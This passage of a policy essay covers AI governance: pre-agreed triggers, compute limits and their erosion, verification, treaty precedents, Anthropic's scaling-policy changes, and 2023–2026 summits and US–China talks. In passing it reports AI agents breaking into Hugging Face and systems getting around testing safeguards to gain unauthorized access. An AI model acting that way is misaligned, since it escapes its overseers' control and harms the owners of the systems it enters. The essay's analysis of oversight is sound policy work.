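Governments and companies can avoid part of the dilemma by agreeing now on how they will respond if a particular finding appears. This lets them debate the response while there is still time, so when the evidence arrives they only have to check whether it meets the agreed condition.

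When OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed that developers use perplexity as a basis for shared safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), explains how the resulting "common limits" would work. Each company would promise not to pass a given level of loss, or of some other measure, until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specified milestone.

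Tying the limits to milestones is important. Suppose the limits were 0.05 apart in log-perplexity. At the old pace, a company would take more than two years to get from one to the next, but at the recent pace, about four months. If each limit merely required a meeting, the meetings would soon come too often for anyone to prepare. If each required a working safety method, development would stop until safety researchers had one, however long that took.

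A limit on loss would also be easy to get around. A company could stop just short of it and work harder on the later stages of training, which have their own alignment problems. It could also spend the waiting period finding better training methods, as Lorica noted in summarizing Anthropic's reply. Companies' loss figures are hard to compare because their models divide text into different units and learn from different data. A workable agreement would need several measures and someone outside the companies to check them.

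Anthropic has already had trouble with a trigger it set for itself. Under its safety policy of July 2026, as Cotra described it, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when capabilities are improving twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared the company's public and private statements. In August the company publicly put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Its private central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

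In November Anthropic told investors that it might reach the threshold imminently, while Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own opinion, concluded that the company already had. Although the threshold was a precise number, the measurement was too imprecise to show whether the company had crossed it. A better rule would take effect as soon as there was a substantial chance that the company had crossed the threshold, and would let an outsider estimate that chance. Even then, people can write triggers only for dangers they have thought of, and few safety plans would have included 1,200 agents coordinating through an internal tool.

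### Using AI to deliberate faster

AI shortens the time available to deliberate, but it could also help people use that time better. MacAskill and Moorhouse want companies and governments to start building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and policy advice now, so that officials are used to them before an intelligence explosion begins. They also want governments to remove rules that make it unnecessarily hard for officials to use AI.

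An AI system could summarize 10,000 public comments overnight or draft a treaty in every official language, but some steps in deliberation have to take time. When Pfizer applied for emergency approval of its COVID-19 vaccine, the US Food and Drug Administration had to give at least 15 days' notice of an advisory meeting, and the meeting took place almost a month after the trial results. Faster analysis would not have shortened the notice period. The agency could have abolished it, but outside experts would then have had less time to prepare their questions.

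The slowest steps limit diplomacy just as they limit research. Suppose AI had made six of the nine years of work on the START treaty ten times faster, and the other three years had still gone to leaders building trust and winning over their own legislatures. The treaty would have taken 3.6 years, which is a big improvement but still longer than most current forecasts allow.

Officials would also need to trust the AI's advice. Today the best AI advisers come from the companies that officials would be trying to regulate, and a misaligned adviser could mislead both sides of a negotiation. AI is therefore most useful for work that people can check, such as finding contradictions in a draft, and less useful for telling a government how much risk to accept.

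### The cost of waiting

Slowing AI development would give researchers time to gather evidence and diplomats time to agree on triggers. Lifland and colleagues would most like an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They warn that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the method for training one.

A pause might delay AI progress by less time than it lasts. If gw is right, OpenAI's pretraining stalled for two years and then caught up unusually fast, because research had continued and computing power had accumulated. A pause that stopped only large training runs could end the same way. To prevent this, governments would also have to restrict some research, as MIRI's draft does, or lift the pause in small steps.

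Waiting could also lead to deaths. Nick Bostrom argued in a 2026 working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, that people now alive might rationally accept a very high risk. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive today will otherwise die of something. If people have 40 years left on average and would live for 1,400 with an aligned superintelligence, building it raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above about 97%.

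That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but a government could also build it later. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, but launching it today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone. A year's delay then saves lives on balance if safety research during that year cuts the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Further delay is worthwhile as long as each additional year reduces the risk by about that much. Bostrom found that under many assumptions the best plan is to approach superintelligence quickly, then pause briefly before fully deploying it, while researchers can study the actual system. He also warned that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

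The argument assumes that superintelligence would greatly extend human lives, which nobody can promise, and it ignores future generations. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom had instead counted everyone who might ever live, and concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Both calculations can be correct because they answer different moral questions.

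People now alive would also disagree about delay. A 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.1% chance of dying in the next year, while an 80-year-old has about a 5% chance. If each cared only about their own survival and faced the same 20% risk, the 20-year-old would accept a year's delay that cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. The 80-year-old would want a cut of about 4 points, and a patient with a few months to live might oppose any delay.

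## Whether a single agreement would hold

Even if governments agreed on how long to wait and signed a treaty in time, its rules would have to keep working for years while AI changed and some members looked for ways around them. Rules about AI go out of date unusually fast because computing power, the easiest thing for inspectors to measure, becomes a worse guide to danger every year.

### How a limit on training compute works

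Most proposals limit the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Training a language model takes about six operations for each parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

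The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law on frontier models starts at 10²⁶. Developers decide how much computation to use before training starts, so they know in advance whether they will cross a limit like these. A test for dangerous abilities has to wait until there is a model to test, and by then somebody may have stolen it.

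Lawmakers who cap training compute want to control abilities, such as helping to design a virus, but the compute needed for any given ability keeps falling as researchers find better algorithms and training data. If it falls by a factor of g each year, an ability that takes C operations today will take C ÷ gᵗ operations in t years. With a threefold fall each year, an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁶ ÷ 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, in three years. If the cap is 10²⁶ operations, a developer could then build a model with that ability using less than 4% of the allowed compute.

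A fixed compute limit also becomes too strict over time. The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so ordinary commercial products will eventually exceed a limit that lawmakers set for exceptional ones.

### How fast the limit goes out of date

The threefold figure comes from older research on pretraining. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws on a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, in which the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year.

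Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure. They used 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Then they looked at three families of Meta's LLaMA models to see how much capability extra compute buys when the training recipe stays the same. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among the best models, capability was also rising by 0.297 units a year for reasons other than extra compute. To get the same gain from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply it by

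e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Sixfold a year is probably the best central estimate of algorithmic progress for a treaty, because it covers newer models and a wide range of tasks. It is very uncertain, since results for the three LLaMA families ranged from no improvement to 50-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for tenfold or more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest estimate, 60-fold, by tracking the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. One commenter on the LessWrong version thought 60-fold was too high but threefold was too low.

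The table applies these rates to an ability that needs 10²⁶ operations today. Assuming an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, completing them in 100 days now takes about 11,600 chips.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Operations needed in three years | H100s needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2.7-fold | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 590 |
| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 430 |
| 6-fold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 54 |
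| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10²³ | 12 |
| 60-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1 (in about 5 days) |

The table may overstate how soon small groups could catch up, because better algorithms seem to help large training runs much more than small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with a possible gain of only 20-fold for very small runs of 10¹⁶ operations. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations, pairing each year's public training recipe with each year's public data. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than twofold a year.

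*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which capability can never exceed the square of the training compute. With 10 units of compute, even perfect algorithms couldn't raise capability above 100. If that were true, a treaty that froze compute would eventually stop better algorithms from raising capability. However, the experiments used far less compute than a treaty would govern, so negotiators couldn't safely rely on them.

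Patel and Han's result also implies that this process would be harder to slow by restricting research. If a government had banned work on new algorithms but ignored the filtering of web pages, most of the gain they measured would still have occurred.

Another option is Pachocki's proposed limit on pretraining loss. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, thought loss would be a better basis for pacing AI than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Unlike a limit on compute, a limit on loss wouldn't have to fall every time somebody found a better algorithm. But inspectors can count chips without access to the model, whereas to measure its loss they would need that access and text the model had never seen.

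### What inspectors can check

Inspectors can find a large training run fairly easily. With servers and cooling, 11,600 H100s draw about 16 megawatts, about as much as 13,000 American homes use. The building needs a substation and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, and the electricity company knows how much power it uses. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory, as MIRI's draft requires.

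Inspectors could also check which chips enter and leave a data center by monitoring its gates, a method known as portal monitoring. American inspectors used this method from 1988 at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, where they lived beside the factory and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

Finding out what declared chips are doing is harder, since the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for customers. MIRI's draft treaty would let its technical body restrict the numerical precision of calculations. Training usually uses low-precision numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while many scientific simulations need 64, so a chip limited to high-precision arithmetic could forecast the weather but would train AI very slowly. Scher and colleagues also point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) increasingly supplements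 its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance. Inspectors could repeat part of a computation to check whether the owner had described it truthfully, though this is more difficult in data centers with several kinds of chips, which may round numbers differently.

Nobody has a good way to check for improved training methods, stolen models or small computing clusters. An engineer can memorize a better training method, and a thief can carry a finished model on a disk. A cluster of 54 chips would fit in a small room and use about as much power as 60 homes, so it wouldn't stand out to satellites or the electricity company. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that, because chips and algorithms keep getting more efficient, inspectors have to monitor a large amount of computing power from the start or keep increasing the amount they monitor. *The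 Closing Window* (2026) warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

Small gaps in the inspectors' records would also grow. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), an economic model of restraint on AI, assumes that the world's installed compute doubles every six months. If inspectors always missed 1% of it, then after three years the total would have grown 64-fold, and the hidden part would equal 64% of all the compute in the world today.

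In the same model, AI research speeds up as AI improves. If nobody slows the research down, the first half of the rise in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about three. A three-month dispute over access to a data center might do little harm early on, but later it could last longer than the period in which inspection mattered.

### Nuclear weapons

Governments first tried to settle the control of nuclear weapons all at once. On June 14, 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with the uranium mines, and inspect all other nuclear activities. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its existing ones, but only once the system was working.

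Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not go ahead without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

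The same problem could arise with AI if the leading country wanted to keep its best models until inspections had proved reliable. But the Baruch Plan is weak evidence about whether a comprehensive agreement would last, because it never came into force. Stalin had already decided to build a bomb and might have refused any terms. The United States also had a monopoly on nuclear weapons then, while several American and Chinese companies now have advanced AI.

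The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, was less ambitious. It let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, though they promised to negotiate toward disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted IAEA inspections, and in return they could get help with nuclear energy. Members hold a review conference every five years, and in 1995 they extended the treaty indefinitely.

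The NPT has worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but there are nine today. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, tested a bomb three years later. It is hard to say how much of the restraint came from the treaty, because American promises of protection also gave countries such as Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb.

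Much of the useful work on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty happened outside its review conferences, two of which, in 2015 and 2022, failed to agree on a final document. Iraq was a member and let inspectors into its declared sites while it worked secretly at others. After inspectors discovered this program in 1991, the IAEA drew up an additional protocol, approved in 1997, that made inspection stricter without changing the treaty's text. It gives inspectors more information and wider access in the countries that accept it.

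Inspectors enforcing an AI agreement would have a harder job than the IAEA's. The agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and the physics behind that figure hasn't changed since 1970. If the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb had fallen sixfold each year, the agency would have been looking for about a gram after five years.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention shows the risk of a ban without inspectors. The treaty opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in March 1975, banning the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

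The Soviet government was one of three that kept the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention, while also setting up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organization that came to employ tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons program. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the official account changed only in 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

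Members later tried to add inspections. They negotiated from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, saying that it wouldn't catch cheats and would put national security and trade secrets at risk. The convention still has no verification system. So when governments put off a difficult provision until after signing, they may never agree on it.

The Biological Weapons Convention still has value because it stigmatizes biological weapons and gives other countries grounds to condemn anyone who builds them. It also suggests that how hard an AI treaty is to verify depends on which part of AI it covers. A large data center is much easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory, which can look like a vaccine factory. Research on algorithms and training on small clusters are hard to detect, much like biological weapons work, and more of the danger will come from them as training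 gets cheaper.

### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for a treaty that members strengthen over time. Countries signed it in 1987 to protect the ozone layer from chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which people used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. At first it required members only to halve their use of five CFCs by about the end of the century. Scientists soon knew this was too little. In 1990 the members agreed to end the use of these chemicals by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved the date to 1996. An amendment in 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate.

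The members could move quickly because the treaty includes a procedure for changing its own rules. Panels of experts assess the science and technology at least every four years. If the members can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich members and most developing ones can tighten the schedule for a listed chemical. The change then binds all members without new ratification. Only new chemicals require a formal amendment. The protocol also restricts trade with countries outside it, which gave them a reason to join. A fund set up in 1990 helps poorer members pay for substitutes.

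Every country in the UN has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals they set out to control. The ozone layer should return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by around 2040. But someone still has to monitor compliance. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since 2012, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities took action.

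Negotiators of an AI agreement could copy the procedure, but they would lack several of the Montreal Protocol's advantages. Chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, while nobody has a safe substitute that would give its owner the same power as a superintelligence. A country that gave up CFCs wasn't worried that a rival would use them to win a war. Scientists could also detect cheating from air samples taken thousands of miles away, but a secret training run doesn't leave traces like that.

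### Asilomar

In the best example of a single meeting producing agreement, scientists took less than a week to agree on how to handle a new technology. By 1974 they had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that an altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer genes or resistance to antibiotics. That July, eleven of them, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter asking colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. Researchers around the world seem to have complied.

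About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California from February 24 to 27, 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if its precautions matched the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. The research that followed has caused no known epidemic, and it soon led to human insulin made by bacteria for people with diabetes.

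The scientists at Asilomar agreed on a principle, but officials and researchers spent years working out how to apply it. A government advisory committee first met the day after the conference ended, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) took until June 1976 to issue detailed guidelines. Universities set up committees to review experiments locally. As evidence grew that the danger was smaller than people had feared, the NIH relaxed the rules, starting with a major revision in 1978.

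Asilomar was also an easier case than superintelligence. Only a few laboratories could do the work, most of their scientists depended on public grants, and a university that broke the NIH's rules could lose its funding. Few companies had money at stake yet. The danger also turned out to be small, so we don't know whether the precautions would have contained a dangerous organism. The organizers left biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet program was already trying to use the new genetics to make deadlier germs.

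### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Companies can make commitments much faster than governments, but no one outside the company can enforce them. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that tied safeguards to its models' abilities. If a model could help make biological weapons, for example, the company would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

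Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement:

- The thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant that the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the results came in.
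- Governments had acted slowly, and politicians had become more interested in competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. A report from the think tank RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who also attributed the change to competition, arguing that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company kept its existing safeguards and promised public risk reports every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it says are not binding.

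According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments were worthless. The most detailed assessment, *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund, is more mixed. They worried that the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also complained that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

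But Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. A footnote in the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. The policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund thought it better for the company to be honest about its limits than to maintain a promise it wouldn't keep.

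A treaty could solve part of this problem. If every leading developer had to stop at the same point, Anthropic couldn't say that pausing would only put it behind less careful rivals. The thresholds would still be ambiguous, though, and countries would have the same incentive as Anthropic to deny that they had reached one. Outsiders would need to test the most advanced models.

The change also shows that flexibility can be hard to tell from backsliding. Under the old policy, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped this threshold and kept only a higher one, for AI that doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic then issued three more versions by May 26. Perhaps each revision reflected something the company had learned, but the company was writing the rules it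 had to obey. The members of the Montreal Protocol had independent scientific assessments when they revised their rules, and no single chemical company could relax the limits for itself.

### What one agreement can fix

An agreement can settle matters that don't depend on the current state of AI. It can require owners to declare their chips and admit inspectors, restrict sales to countries outside the agreement, and specify who decides what happens when a country refuses an inspection. It can also set the voting rule for later changes. These provisions are worth getting right at the start because members who later benefit from a gap may block attempts to close it. The long failure to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention suggests as much.

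Any number in the agreement will need regular revision. The next table shows how much the compute needed for a given ability would fall between reviews if an AI agreement used the review schedules of other agreements.

| Time between reviews | Example | Fall at 3-fold a year | Fall at 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 5 years | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 243-fold | 7,776-fold |
| 4 years | Montreal Protocol's expert assessments | 81-fold | 1,296-fold |
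| 3 years | MIRI's draft treaty | 27-fold | 216-fold |
| 1 year | An annual meeting | 3-fold | 6-fold |

MIRI's draft allows emergency changes in addition to its three-year conference. A treaty could also build in the decline by automatically lowering the limit sixfold every year. But after three years, the limit would be eight times too strict if the true rate of decline were threefold, and almost five times too loose if it were tenfold. Somebody would still have to measure the rate and correct the schedule.

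The speed of AI progress is hard to measure quickly. Ho and colleagues used artificial data to test whether their capability scale could detect a sudden doubling in that speed. It usually did so within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the tests in which nothing had changed. A treaty that tightened its limits automatically after every alarm would often do so for no reason, so people would have to look at other evidence and decide.

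Even a well-maintained limit on compute might work for only a few years. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, an ability that now takes 11,600 H100s would take a single chip after about five years. If it falls threefold, that would take about eight and a half years. Members would have to use that time to find other protection. They might restrict more kinds of research, or make the ability less dangerous, for instance by stockpiling vaccines and repairing software that an AI could attack.

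## What the talks of 2023 to 2026 have produced

No treaty yet limits the training of frontier AI, but governments have been meeting to discuss its risks since November 2023, which is long enough to judge whether the meetings are producing governance. The signs would be that someone checks whether the parties kept their earlier promises, and that the promises get stricter or become law. The meetings are achieving very little if leaders keep making the same promises in new words.

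### Four summits

The main series of summits began at Bletchley Park in England. None of its declarations is legally binding.

| Summit | Who signed the main declaration | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, and countries should study the risks together |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries, without China, and the EU | AI should be safe, innovative and inclusive, and safety institutes should cooperate |
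| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | AI should be open, inclusive and sustainable |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and international organizations, including the United States and China | More people should share in AI's benefits |

The most useful results of the Bletchley summit came from decisions governments made around it. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, and leading companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. In late 2024, the two institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI under this arrangement. Governments also asked Bengio to lead an international scientific report on AI safety, which came out in full in January 2025 and again in February 2026.

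The most demanding promises came from the Seoul summit, where 16 companies, later joined by four more, committed to publishing safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each company would define an intolerable level of risk in its framework, and would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. By the end of 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published frameworks.

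Publishing a safety framework is easier than following it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety information, though Google said it was keeping its promises. Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause in February 2026, a few days after the New Delhi summit. The Seoul commitments had no procedure for deciding whether either company had broken its promises.

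Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also promised at Seoul to work out shared thresholds for severe risk, with proposals to be ready before the Paris summit. The Paris summit did not adopt any. US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and the United States refused to sign the declaration. Britain also refused, complaining that the text was vague about global governance and had too little on national security. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that June the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though both continued to test models.

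The United States signed again in New Delhi, but the declaration required little of frontier AI developers. Companies separately promised to share statistics on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

The United States and China both signed the declarations at Bletchley and New Delhi. The Bletchley declaration described a danger without assigning specific duties, and the New Delhi declaration was mostly about access to AI. China did not sign the Seoul declaration, and the company commitments were voluntary.

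### The United Nations

The UN started later but created more permanent institutions. In September 2024 its members agreed in principle to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly established both in August 2025 without a vote. In February 2026 it appointed the panel's members by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

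A General Assembly resolution of this kind doesn't bind governments, but it does instruct the UN, so the panel has to report every year whether or not the United States supports it. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI and allows it to inform policy but not to prescribe it.

The first Global Dialogue took place over two days in Geneva in July 2026, the same month as the panel's preliminary report. All UN members could take part, and the next session is planned for New York in 2027. The Dialogue's mandate calls for a summary by its co-chairs, so governments can attend without negotiating or accepting a common text. This makes it easy for countries to join, but the Dialogue would produce the same kind of document whether they agreed or disagreed.

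The panel proved useful sooner than the Dialogue did. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the panel examined the incident within months and explained what it suggested about loss of control. Governments without their own experts could use an assessment that neither OpenAI nor the US government had written. If the UN had started to recruit a panel only after the break-in, it would probably still have been arguing over the members. But the panel can't demand documents from a company or order it to change anything.

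### New promises in September 2026

AI companies responded quickly to the break-in. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would also hold back some of its development. On September 23, the chief executives of both companies and the head of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council.

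Two days earlier, Finland and Norway had led the release of the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. It mentions recent systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real systems, and it makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
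2. Governments and regional organizations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

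The first request largely repeats what companies had promised at Bletchley and Seoul, except for the word "mandatory". A company can't usefully make a test mandatory for itself, so that part needs a legislature. The third request is more ambitious than anything in the four summit declarations, although governments would only have to "explore" the idea. It also depends on capability thresholds, which ministers had promised to work on 28 months earlier. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, it fell about 65-fold in that time, so any compute threshold chosen in Seoul would already have needed several revisions.

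The list of signatories published by the President of Finland included Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, but not the United States or China, where nearly all the leading developers are based. The hosts of the four summits, Britain, South Korea, France and India, were also missing. Their absence doesn't prove they disagreed, since the text remained open for signature and France had its own initiative, the Paris Call, in November. But governments that had already hosted a summit on the subject might have been the easiest to recruit.

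The signatories already have some powers, but the Call doesn't add to them. The European Commission, for example, enforces the EU's AI Act, and an American company that wants European customers has to follow it.

The White House took a different approach on September 29, when six companies accepted the internal controls, outside audits and board oversight described earlier. These commitments are supposed to be "morally binding". Nobody could sue a company merely for breaking them, though a regulator might argue that a broken public promise had deceived customers.

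In July 2023 the Biden White House persuaded seven companies to make voluntary commitments on AI, including outside testing and better protection against theft, and nine more joined later. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani (2025) graded all 16 on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over 50%, but it was 17% for protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Some companies may have had good security without disclosing it, but the public could not then tell whether they were keeping their word.

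The 2026 accord might do better if the outside auditors publish what they find. If each company chooses its auditor and keeps the report private, the public will be in much the same position as before.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the American delegation, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated the talks as a specialized channel for managing risks, while the Chinese side saw them more as one way to stabilize the whole relationship. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments said so publicly.

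Official talks on AI then stopped for more than two years, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called remarkable given how fast AI was developing. Unofficial meetings continued. At the thirteenth round of one series, in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 American and Chinese participants worked through scenarios and compared what each side meant by "loss of control", according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), published by CISS, the Tsinghua University center where Xiao is deputy director. Agreeing on terms matters because an official who receives a warning that a model is "out of control" needs to know whether it has deleted a file or escaped onto the internet.

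Trump and Xi agreed to restart government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. AI came up next in New York on September 20, during trade negotiations between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents, and that the negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

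Later that week Xi visited the White House, and the two governments announced a permanent dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's term, but China's statement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The difference matters little for an incident channel, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty, because the parties would need to know whether a rule covers every chatbot or only machines far beyond human ability.

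The differences were larger after the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favored at least "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation meant to control AI and would not allow such regulation. Bessent then announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither agreement.

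| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange after September | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Reporting channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Guardrails | At least a minimum, not defined | No mention |
| Military AI | Humans involved in major military actions | No mention |
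| General aim | Manage shared risks and keep the American lead | Guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

The two governments often emphasize different parts of a meeting, so Xinhua's silence doesn't mean that Xi rejected the military agreement. But in 2024 both published their agreement on nuclear weapons, so each could quote it if the other broke it. In describing the new agreement, Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any" military decision an AI makes, and then that no "major" military operation should start without a human, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A ship's automatic missile defenses might break the first rule but not the second. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither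 side had explained how the agreement would work.

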